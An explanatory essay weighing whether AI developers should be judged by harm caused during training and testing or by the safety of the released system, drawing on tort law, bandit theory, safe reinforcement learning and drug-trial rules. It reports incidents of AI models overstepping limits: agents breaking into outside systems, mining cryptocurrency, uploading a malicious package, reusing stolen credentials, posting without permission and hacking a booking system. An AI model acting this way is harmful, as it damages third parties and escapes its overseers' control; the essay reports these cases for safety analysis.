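# Judging AI developers by the harm they cause along the way or by the safety of the final system

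## Two ways to judge an AI developer

There are two ways to judge how safe an AI developer has been. The final-safety standard is based on the expected harm of the system the developer finally releases. The cumulative-harm standard is based on the total harm the developer has caused up to the date of judgment. That total includes development harm, which is harm to people or property from training, testing or internal use before release, and any harm the system causes after release.

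For most goods the choice hardly matters, because testing a toaster, for example, endangers nobody outside the factory. For AI models it can matter a good deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model chiefly responsible was one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so anyone who judged OpenAI only by its products would miss the incident.

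Harm here means injury to people, loss of money or property, and intrusion into computer systems or private data. The comparison excludes disputes about copyright in training data, data labellers' pay and conditions, and data centres' energy use, because these depend on other questions.

### From the first training run to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration of the model into a working system, deployment, and monitoring with updates. To work out whom a model can hurt, it is easier to divide the process by whom the model can reach, a group that grows as the work goes on.

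Suppose a developer is building an agent, a model that can run programs, browse the web and work towards a goal over many steps. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, and while it only predicts text it can do very little harm. Post-training is riskier because developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, and training an agent this way requires letting it act on real machines. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), an agent called ROME opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Its developers learned of this from security alerts. The developer bore the cost of the mining, but such a connection could also let an agent affect people outside the company.

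Tests can harm the people who take part in them. In a trial of how much its model Claude Mythos Preview helped with a virology protocol, Anthropic gave participants a version without the usual safety filters, which the public would never see. Tests can also harm people who have no part in them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environments open to the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

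Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model in its work, often overlaps with testing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal use usually lasts weeks or months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. Internal versions of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers' versions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives examples of such permissions, including reading a company's private code, changing experimental code and launching new training runs. The company's own property and the people whose data it holds are most obviously at risk, but a dishonest employee or someone who steals the model could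 put anyone at risk.

An accident at Meta is an everyday example of harm caused along the way. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee had an AI agent analyse a question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. Acting on that answer exposed sensitive data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. The users whose data was exposed had no say and no way of knowing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued more generally in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that tests just before release do nothing about misbehaviour in training or internal use, and that secret development puts the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

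Many developers practise staged deployment, releasing a system to successively larger groups, or in successive versions, and correcting it between stages. Early users encounter its faults first, and although they chose to take part, their own customers may not have. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan to release it more widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

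After general release, the people at risk include everyone who uses the system and everyone its users affect. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, a user who had grown attached to a chatbot. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a much smaller case involving a bystander. An Australian asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else.

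### Two developers compared

Suppose all these harms can be measured in one common unit. Developer A causes 40 units of harm before release, and its system then causes 1 unit per million uses. Developer B causes 5 units before release, and its system then causes 3 units per million uses.

A is the better developer by the final-safety standard, since its system does a third as much harm per use as B's. On release day, B is better by the cumulative-harm standard, because it has caused 5 units of harm and A has caused 40. After *n* million uses of each system, the totals are 40 + *n* for A and 5 + 3*n* for B. These are equal when *n* = 17.5, and A's total is lower after that.

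| Uses of each system | A's total harm | B's total harm | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (release day) | 40 | 5 | B |
| 10 million | 50 | 35 | B |
| 17.5 million | 57.5 | 57.5 | Equal |
| 100 million | 140 | 305 | A |

The crossing point is the gap in development harm divided by the gap in harm per million uses, here 35 divided by 2. If B's system were only slightly worse than A's, at 1.5 units per million, the totals would not meet until 70 million uses. Which developer has caused less total harm therefore depends on the date of the comparison, and a forecast made on release day depends on a guess about how long people will keep using each system.

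Total harm also depends on popularity. If A's system reaches 60 million uses while B's reaches 10 million, A has caused 100 units of harm and B 35, although A's system is still safer to use. Dividing each total by the number of uses would rank A ahead again, at about 1.7 units per million uses against B's 3.5. But a developer could then make its early accidents look small by selling a lot afterwards.

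### Why the units are hard to fill in

To get the figure of 40, somebody must already have added unlike things together. Courts struggle with this whenever they set damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) splits a victim's loss into a part that money can replace and a part that it cannot. A court can look up the price of a wrecked car, but not that of a family photo album, whose worth varies from one owner to the next. Deaths are also hard to value. Courts tend to work from lost earnings, which leads to low damages for the death of a child or an elderly person.

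The choice of weights can determine which developer ranks higher. Suppose A's 40 units are all intrusions into other companies' computers, and every other harm in the example is bodily injury. Someone who thinks the original weighting made intrusions twice as serious as they are would cut A's development harm to 20, and the totals would then cross at 7.5 million uses. If the 40 units were instead cut to an eighth, A would start level with B and have the lower total from the first use.

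Near misses are even harder to judge by actual harm, because the conduct could have done much more harm than it did. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, which comes close to being a near miss, an internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped after concluding in its reasoning that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same episode, it kept attacking in most of the runs, so the restraint may have been luck. If a hundred developers each run a test with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 units each. On average, one of them will end up with a terrible record and the other ninety-nine with a clean one, even though their conduct was identical. A near miss adds little to a running total of actual harm, but a judge applying the final-safety standard can at least treat it as evidence about the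 system if the developer goes on to release that system.

One partial remedy is to record near misses separately. The public monitor of AI events that carries the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) labels events as incidents or hazards, and a hazard only has to have been capable of leading to harm. These labels don't determine how much a near miss should count in judging a developer.

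Even actual harm isn't counted until somebody looks for it. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company didn't find until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company that had never searched would appear to have a better record. Fear of lawsuits could also discourage companies from investigating or documenting the risks of their models, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

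The final-safety standard has its own problem, because the final system can be hard to identify. ChatGPT consists of several models plus a chat interface, content processing and web access, and OpenAI can change any of these after release. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model on what they learn from its use. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems are even less stable, since they have no customers who need a stable version and can change continuously, so an assessment soon goes out of date. Models also help to build their successors, so harm from one model's internal use may count as harm from developing the next. Mythos Preview was kept from general release, so on a strict reading it would have no final system to judge.

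The obvious fix is to pick a date and rate whichever version is in general use then. This works, but the ranking can depend on the date. Suppose B updates its system after 10 million uses and lowers the rate from 3 units per million to 1, the same as A's. A was ahead on final safety until the update, which makes the two level. By then B has caused 35 units of harm and A 50, so if both systems are used equally from then on, B's total stays 15 units lower. The first version caused 30 of B's 35 units. That harm came from a finished product when it happened, but after the update it looks more like harm from developing the second version, especially if B found the fault by observing those failures.

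### Regulation before the event, liability after it

Lawmakers can regulate a risk before anyone is harmed or leave the matter to the courts afterwards. Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets safety rules, checks whether companies follow them, and can penalise breaches that hurt nobody, including near misses. Licensing is a stricter form of regulation in which a company needs permission before it develops or releases a model.

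Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a victim sues and a court may order the company to pay. Most of the relevant law is tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs outside contract. Regulation can fill some of its gaps. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the full harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. The second and third points matter a lot for AI, because no company can pay out more than it has, and the victim of a theft may never find out that an AI system was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues want both liability and regulation, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

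Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A court compares what the company did with what a careful company would have done, and industry safety standards count as evidence. The duty applies even before a model is released. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers testing a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The developer may be liable for poor containment even though it has sold nothing. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, however bad the damage.

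Strict liability makes an injurer liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply it mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Shavell compares it with negligence in a short model, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm if one happens. The best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, a company chooses that level because it bears the cost of both care and accidents. It also does so under a negligence rule, provided the court sets the standard of care at that level, because meeting the standard is the cheapest way to avoid liability.

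Negligence and strict liability differ in how often they lead developers to take risks. Suppose a careful test costs a developer 2 units, brings it 4 units of benefit, and still leaves 3 units of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the developer runs the test because it pays only the 2 units. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the harm, bringing its total cost to 5, so it would cancel the test. Strict liability therefore comes closer to the cumulative-harm standard, at least for harm that victims can trace and prove. American developers may not face strict liability soon. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

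Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm caused by a defective product. In the United States it mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence, and the mixture varies by state. Courts there have disagreed about whether software is a product. Garcia's suit claims both product liability and negligence, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed it to go ahead in 2025. Her son was using a chatbot already on the market, whereas negligence is the more natural claim for somebody hurt by a model still being tested.

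## Why learning safely and ending up safe can conflict

The comparison of developers A and B assumed that the one with the safer system had done more harm beforehand. There is reason to expect this, because finding out which of two options is safer usually requires trying both, and the worse one does harm in the meantime. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1930s, mostly for medical trials, and a small trial is enough to show it exactly.

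### A trial of two treatments

Suppose one treatment for a disease works for 70% of patients and another for 50%, but doctors don't know which is which. They treat 200 patients, then give every later patient the treatment with the higher observed success rate, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

Cumulative regret is the loss suffered while learning, compared with giving everybody the best treatment from the start. If *b* is the best treatment's success rate and *s*(*t*) is the success rate of the treatment that patient *t* receives, the cumulative regret after *n* patients is

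*R*(*n*) = [*b* − *s*(1)] + [*b* − *s*(2)] + … + [*b* − *s*(*n*)].

Simple regret is the expected loss from the final choice, for each person who follows it. If *f* is the success rate of the treatment that the doctors end up choosing, and E[*f*] is its average over all the ways the trial could turn out, then

*r*(*n*) = *b* − E[*f*].

Here *R* is 0.2 times the number of patients who get the worse treatment, and *r* is 0.2 times the probability of choosing wrongly. The final-safety standard corresponds to simple regret, *r*. The cumulative-harm standard corresponds to *R* plus *r* for every later patient, because it also includes harm after release.

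An even split gives 100 patients the worse treatment, which causes about 20 extra failures. The gap between the two observed success rates will average 0.2, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or about 0.068. The doctors will choose wrongly only if the gap falls below zero, which is almost three standard deviations below its average and happens about 0.2% of the time.

If 190 patients get the better treatment and 10 get the worse one, the trial causes only 2 extra failures. But ten patients provide very little information about a treatment, so the standard deviation rises to about 0.162 and the doctors choose wrongly about 11% of the time. After *m* later patients, the expected total is about 20 + 0.0003*m* extra failures for the even split and 2 + 0.0216*m* for the 190/10 split.

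| Later patients | Even split: total extra failures | 190 to 10 split: total extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 |
| 500 | 20.2 | 12.8 |
| 850 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.2 | 218 |

The even split does less total harm if more than about 850 later patients are treated according to the result. These figures use the normal curve, which is only a rough fit for a group of ten, and an exact count puts the threshold closer to 800. RAND, a research organisation, has done a similar calculation for fleets of self-driving cars that improve as they drive.

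For a rare disease, there may never be 850 later patients. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* argues that trials for such diseases should put their own participants first, because a trial may enrol a large share of everyone who has the disease.

The 190 to 10 split is unrealistic, however, because doctors who knew which treatment to favour wouldn't need a trial. If they picked the favourite by tossing a coin, half the time they would give 190 patients the worse treatment, causing 38 extra failures. The average would then be 20 extra failures, the same as for an even split, and they would still choose the wrong treatment at the end of the trial about 10% of the time. A real adaptive rule has to start with a roughly even split and move patients towards the treatment that is doing better as results come in.

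### A limit on doing well at both

How well can such a rule do? Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved a limit. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown chances of paying out, and a player who pulls one arm per round. Suppose a rule for pulling arms guarantees that its expected cumulative regret never exceeds a constant times some function *ε*(*n*), whatever the arms' success rates. Then for any three or more arms with different success rates, all below 100%, there is some ordering of the arms for which

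expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−*D* × *ε*(*n*)).

Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and *D* is a constant that depends on the success rates. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger this lower bound on the simple regret. The ordering matters because a rule that always pulled the first arm would look perfect whenever the first arm was the best.

The proof considers the case where the best arm and the worst arm have both produced only failures. The results then don't show which is better, so any rule will choose the best arm at most half the time, averaged over all orderings of the arms. An arm with success rate *p* fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks quickly as *k* grows. But a rule with low cumulative regret has to give up quickly on an arm that keeps failing, so *k* stays small and the rule can drop the best arm after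 an unlucky start.

The best achievable cumulative regret grows like the logarithm of *n*. Substituting this into the formula makes the floor fall only as a power of *n*, so doubling the length of the trial divides the floor by a fixed factor. Pulling the arms in strict rotation does much better in the long run. For the two treatments above, Bubeck and colleagues' guarantee for rotation puts the chance of a wrong choice below 1.9% after 200 patients and below 0.04% after 400. But the number of patients given the worse treatment then grows in proportion to the size of the trial.

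The theorem needs at least three arms, so it doesn't strictly cover the trial of two treatments, and according to the paper it should be read as a result about very long trials. In the paper's simulations with 20 arms and moderate numbers of rounds, a rule built for low cumulative regret also made better final choices than rotation, which uses most of its pulls on poor arms. Low cumulative regret also guarantees a fairly good final choice if the player picks an arm at random, in proportion to how often each was pulled, because the expected simple regret is then the expected cumulative regret divided by *n*. But the final choice could have been safer still if the player had accepted more regret along the way.

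Bubeck and colleagues also discuss when each kind of regret matters. In a trial for a severe disease, losses during the test count because the people in it are patients who need a cure. A cosmetics company testing how well several creams moisturise skin can ignore losses during the test and care only about the cream it sells. An AI developer can do the same only as long as its tests hurt nobody.

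### What adaptive trials gain and lose

*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) used simulated trials to measure the conflict at realistic trial sizes. In one set, 148 patients received either a control treatment that worked 30% of the time or a new one that worked 50% of the time. Under equal randomisation, each patient had a 50% chance of getting either treatment. Thompson sampling also assigned patients at random, but with odds based on the current evidence about which treatment was better. The Gittins index scored each treatment on its results so far, with a bonus for having been tried less, and each patient got the treatment with the higher score.

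| Rule | Average successes among 148 patients | Statistical power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 80% |
| Gittins index | 70 | 36% |

The Gittins index came within 4 successes of the 74 expected if every patient had received the better treatment. But it had low statistical power, which is the chance that a trial detects a real difference by the usual standard of evidence, so it usually failed to show that the treatment was better. On average, it left only 19 patients in the control group. Its estimates were also biased, because a treatment that does badly at first by chance gets no more patients whose results might correct the impression.

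Despite its low power, the Gittins index settled on the wrong treatment in only 0.35% of the simulated trials. By the same approximation as before, picking the higher success rate after an even split of 148 patients would go wrong about 0.6% of the time. The two measures aren't quite the same, but there is no sign here that the adaptive rule chose worse. Its main disadvantage was weaker evidence that its choice was right. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) finds a similar division in theory: accurately measuring how much better one option is forces cumulative regret up, while finding the best option does not. An AI developer that has to convince a regulator or a customer needs strong evidence as well as a correct judgment about its system.

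With more treatments, some adaptive rules produce both more successes and more statistical power than equal randomisation. Villar and colleagues ran four-arm trials with 423 patients, in which one treatment worked 50% of the time and the other three worked 30% of the time. Equal randomisation produced 148 successes and 81% power, while Thompson sampling produced 172 and 88%. The Gittins index produced 198 successes but only 43% power. When they reserved one patient in four for the control treatment and used the index to allocate the rest, the trials had 182 successes and 93% power. Protecting a small comparison group therefore removed most of the conflict between treating patients well during the trial and detecting the better treatment.

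These rules need each patient's result before the next patient arrives, which is rarely possible in medicine. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial that did use an adaptive rule. It tested ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, on critically ill babies, and the rule raised the odds of a baby being assigned whichever treatment was succeeding. Eleven babies got ECMO and survived, and the only one who got the conventional treatment died. Partly because one baby makes a very weak comparison group, researchers ran a second trial with fixed randomisation. Some babies in that trial therefore got the conventional treatment, which the adaptive rule had spared all but one baby in the first.

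Statisticians still disagree about whether clinical trials should use early results to assign treatments. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* defends bandits as ideal models for trials and objects to researchers who avoid learning early results so that they can keep randomising. Actual trials also limit harm through stopping rules and consent, which the bandit model leaves out.

### Scoring harm during training separately

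Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because an agent that learns by trial and error will try some harmful actions. Research on limiting that harm is called safe exploration. Researchers in this field usually give the agent a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unsafe events, such as hitting an obstacle. They then look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit *d*. If the limit applies only to the final policy, unsafe events caused by earlier policies during training don't count toward it.

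Ray, Achiam and Amodei therefore proposed three separate scores in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*: the final policy's reward, whether the final policy keeps to the limit, and the average cost per step over all of training. They tested these scores on simulated robots in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* tasks (2019). They chose an average so that training runs of different lengths could be compared, but admitted that a much longer run could dilute a bad start. Similarly, if a developer is judged by its average harm per use, heavy use makes its early accidents count for less.

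The ranking puts final safety first, so any agent that ends up over the limit ranks below every agent that ends up within it. Between two agents within the limit, the better one has a higher reward or a lower training cost and is no worse on the other measure.

Across 18 tasks, Ray and colleagues' two most successful safety methods cut final violations to about 2% or 3% of an ordinary learner's, but cut unsafe events during training only to about a quarter. The training score includes every unsafe event, so part of that quarter was within the permitted limit. The method with fewer final violations had more unsafe events during training, but the differences were small and there were only three runs per task, so this may be chance. Ray and colleagues thought that standard methods of this kind would always have trouble limiting unsafe events during training, because these methods must keep experiencing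 such events to learn about them.

A clearer case comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster set of simulated tasks. If *C*(*t*) is the cost of the agent's policy at time *t* in training, their measure of cumulative violation is

the average over training of max(*C*(*t*) − *d*, 0), divided by *d*.

A score of 0 means that the agent never went over the limit, and a score of 0.5 means that its average overshoot was half the limit. In one task, a two-legged robot had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. Every method finished within the limit, so they would all look safe if judged only by their final results. But all except one had gone over it during training, one of them by more than the limit on average, and the exception barely learned the task. A clean record in training can just mean that the agent attempted little, and the same could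 be true of a developer.

*SHAPO* (2026) goes further and makes its main goal minimising the total cost of all the policies tried in training, provided the agent still learns to do its task well. Other recent methods try to avoid the conflict by keeping every policy within the cost limit. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, keeps a running total of its costs, and switches back to the safe policy when continuing might break the limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy tried in training is safe, including the final one.

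So the conflict can be avoided, but only with some prior knowledge. These methods need a safe policy to start from, and the agent earns less reward when it falls back on that policy. An agent that searches only among policies it already knows to be safe may also never find the best one, so *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* includes a way to enlarge the safe set. A developer building an agent with new abilities may have no safe version of those abilities to start from.

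### Where the comparison breaks down

In the trial of two treatments, each patient adds at most one failure to the total. The standard theory assumes that losses are bounded like this, and it allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A shrinking average is little use if one mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose the first test of a system has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a catastrophe, the second 1 in 3, the third 1 in 4 and so on. By the 99th test the risk is down to 1%, and the average risk per test has been about 4%. But the chance of getting through all 99 tests without a catastrophe is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 99/100, which is 1%.

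*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with a product of this kind. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over the whole time it is learning. The agent cannot rely on trial and error alone, because any untried action could be disastrous, so it is allowed to ask a mentor what to do.

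Even with a mentor, an agent in the general case provably must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation tends to be safe in similar ones, the agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also requires total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero.

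Limits on average cost have a related weakness. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a policy as safe in training if its expected cost is within the limit, but a single run can still go far over it. For severe harms such as car accidents, *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the limit should be zero, because any higher limit requires an arbitrary choice about how much risk is acceptable. However, an agent may learn little if it is never allowed to make a mistake.

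The comparison also assumes that people can see the harm. Doctors record whether each patient recovers, but Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts missed one of its four break-ins. A developer can't learn from harm that nobody notices. Catastrophic risk is even harder to observe because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

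The risk of harm must also stay the same from one case to the next. In a clinical trial, the 200th patient's chances are the same as the first patient's, so every result informs the final choice. But AI developers keep changing their models, and they may learn little about the next version from an accident with the current one, so a developer could do a lot of harm along the way and end up with a system that is no safer.

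Finally, the conflict disappears if the system can learn the same thing harmlessly in a simulation. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent tries out its riskier behaviour in a learned model of the world. A developer that could have done the same, but tested on real people or real computers, can't defend the harm as necessary for a safer system. Ray and colleagues doubted that simulators would be good enough for everything, and expected interactions between people and AI to be especially hard to simulate. A simulation also has to be isolated from the outside world to prevent harm, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests were not.

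## Drug trials, where harm to participants counts whether or not the drug works

Researchers can't learn everything about a new drug from simulation, because someone eventually has to be the first person to take it. Governments therefore regulate the testing as well as the product. A regulator can stop a trial that endangers participants, however promising the drug is, and the same controls apply even if the drug never reaches the market. Regulators apply the final-safety standard when they decide whether to license a drug, but the rules for trials are much closer to the cumulative-harm standard.

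### The controls on a trial

In the United States, 21 CFR 312 governs trials of experimental drugs, and 45 CFR 46 protects participants in research that the federal government funds or carries out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar ethics rules for privately funded drug trials. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation puts participants' interests above "all other interests", as quoted in *Gaps in the ethical governance of pharmaceutical clinical trials in Europe*. Many countries also follow ICH E6(R3), the 2025 version of an international standard for running trials, and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024. Under the Declaration, the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests.

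Before anyone takes the drug, the company has to test it on cells and animals. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) requires companies to justify their choice of animal, since a drug may act differently on the human version of its target. An American company sends these results to the FDA with its protocol, the detailed plan of the trial, and can start 30 days later unless the agency objects. An EU trial needs explicit authorisation.

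An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, also has to approve the protocol. Under 45 CFR 46, the board needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It can approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits participants can expect and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce.

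Participants then have to give informed consent. Researchers must explain the study's purpose, its foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and participants can leave at any time without penalty. A consent form can't make them give up their right to sue for negligence. The committee can reject a study even if many people would consent to join it.

Drug trials expose more people to the drug at each phase. According to 21 CFR 312, phase 1 trials usually have 20 to 80 participants and look mainly for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials test it on several hundred to several thousand. This resembles the staged deployment of an AI model, except that the drug normally isn't on sale during the trials.

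If a participant has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company must tell the FDA and all its investigators within 15 days. It has only 7 days to tell the FDA if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The EU has the same time limits. The FDA can respond with a clinical hold, which prevents a trial from starting or suspends one under way. It can also impose a hold before anyone is injured if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk. EU countries can also suspend a trial or withdraw its authorisation.

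In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so they can't tell whether it is doing more harm than good. An independent data monitoring board checks for this by looking at the results at intervals, and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. Large trials of treatments for deadly diseases usually have such a board, but FDA rules require one only for emergency research on patients who can't consent.

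Compensation rules vary the most. EU countries must make sure that insurance or something similar covers any damage participants suffer from a trial, and the Declaration of Helsinki also calls for compensation and treatment. The United States doesn't make compensation compulsory. Its rules only require researchers to tell participants, in studies with more than minimal risk, whether any compensation or treatment will be available, so an injured American may have to sue and prove fault. Compulsory compensation is the most direct of all the controls for making a developer pay for harm caused during development.

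### Deciding when to stop

A monitoring board that keeps checking the results is likely to see a false alarm eventually. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the board checks the data five times, stopping the trial if it sees a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The probability of stopping by mistake is then about 14%. A stopping rule, which sets in advance the condition under which the trial must stop, can bring this probability back down to 5%.

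The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used rule in 1979. Let *z* be the observed difference between the two groups divided by its standard deviation. With five evenly spaced looks, the trial stops for benefit at look *k* if

*z* ≥ 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

For a trial with 2,000 patients, half of whom get the drug, the boundaries are as follows.

| Look | Patients in each group so far | *z* needed to stop | Chance of a difference this large if the drug does nothing |
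|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

If 40 of the first 200 patients in the control group had died, the board would stop the trial for benefit only if 9 or fewer had died on the drug. If 200 of the 1,000 control patients had died by the last look, 164 deaths on the drug would be few enough.

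Boards often use a looser boundary for harm, such as *z* = 2 in the wrong direction at any look. At the first look, 58 deaths on the drug against 40 in the control group would be enough to stop the trial. A drug that made no difference would reach this boundary at some point in roughly one trial in fifteen, and a useful drug much less often. Boards can accept these false alarms because stopping for harm takes less evidence than stopping for benefit. A trial that stops early for benefit has to convince the doctors who will prescribe the drug, and early results tend to exaggerate how well it works. A board can stop a trial for harm without proving that the drug is dangerous, as long as the evidence is strong enough that asking more people to take it would be wrong.

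### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, six healthy young men in London became critically ill after receiving the antibody TGN1412 in a trial the regulator had authorised. The German company TeGenero hoped the drug would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It binds to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and activates them directly.

Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) treated the men in intensive care and described what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Eight volunteers had infusions ten minutes apart. Six received 0.1 milligrams of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight, and two received a placebo. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, so six of the eight infusions would have started by the time of the first headache. All six men given the drug had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large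 amounts of inflammatory signals. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. The clinic sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, as the protocol specified, so the results weren't available as the men got worse. All six survived, but one lost fingers and toes, according to *TGN1412 10 years on* (2016) by NIBSC, the British government laboratory that investigated the drug.

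The dose had looked very cautious. Jennifer Sims of AstraZeneca reviewed the calculation for an industry taskforce in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*. A dose of 50 mg/kg had caused no visible harm in animals, which is equivalent to 16 mg/kg in humans after adjusting for body size. The usual method then divides by a safety factor of at least 10, but TeGenero divided by 160 to get 0.1 mg/kg.

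Sims then worked out how much of the drug's target this dose would reach. For a 70 kg man it comes to 7 mg, or about 18.7 nanomoles per litre of blood plasma, against only 0.95 nanomoles of CD28. The antibody occupies half the receptors when its free concentration is 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so

share of receptors occupied = free antibody / (free antibody + 1.88) ≈ 17.8 / (17.8 + 1.88) ≈ 90%.

That might be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 activated one. Sims thought a first dose should occupy less than 10% of the receptors, which means about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the volunteers received. A published experiment on human cells, using the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, suggested a similar dose of about 0.003 mg/kg.

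The safety factor gave little protection because it was based on tests in monkeys. NIBSC later found that monkey blood cells don't respond to the drug as human cells do, so no monkey study could have predicted the reaction. Tests on human cells had also missed the danger, because the antibody does nothing when added to them in solution. It had a powerful effect once NIBSC's scientists dried it onto a plastic plate. Still, monkeys in the early studies had released low levels of cytokines, which may have been a warning. A later review, *TGN1412*, argues that this should have prompted more caution.

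Investigators disagreed about how much of this the regulator should have caught. British regulators blamed an unpredictable effect of the drug. In *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, their spokesperson says the plan to dose everyone within two hours seemed reasonable because the dose was far below those used in animals. An expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, provisionally concluded that the preclinical studies had met the formal requirements but had not predicted a safe human dose, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. The two accounts are compatible, but the second is more worrying because it means a company could follow the rules and still put six people in intensive care.

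British regulators then stopped authorising first trials of similar drugs without additional expert advice, as BioWorld reported soon after the accident. Duff's group made 22 recommendations in its final report (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). It had already proposed the simplest remedy, which was to give the first dose to one person and wait for any reaction before dosing anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). That precaution would not have made TGN1412 a safer drug, but the trial would probably have injured one man instead of six.

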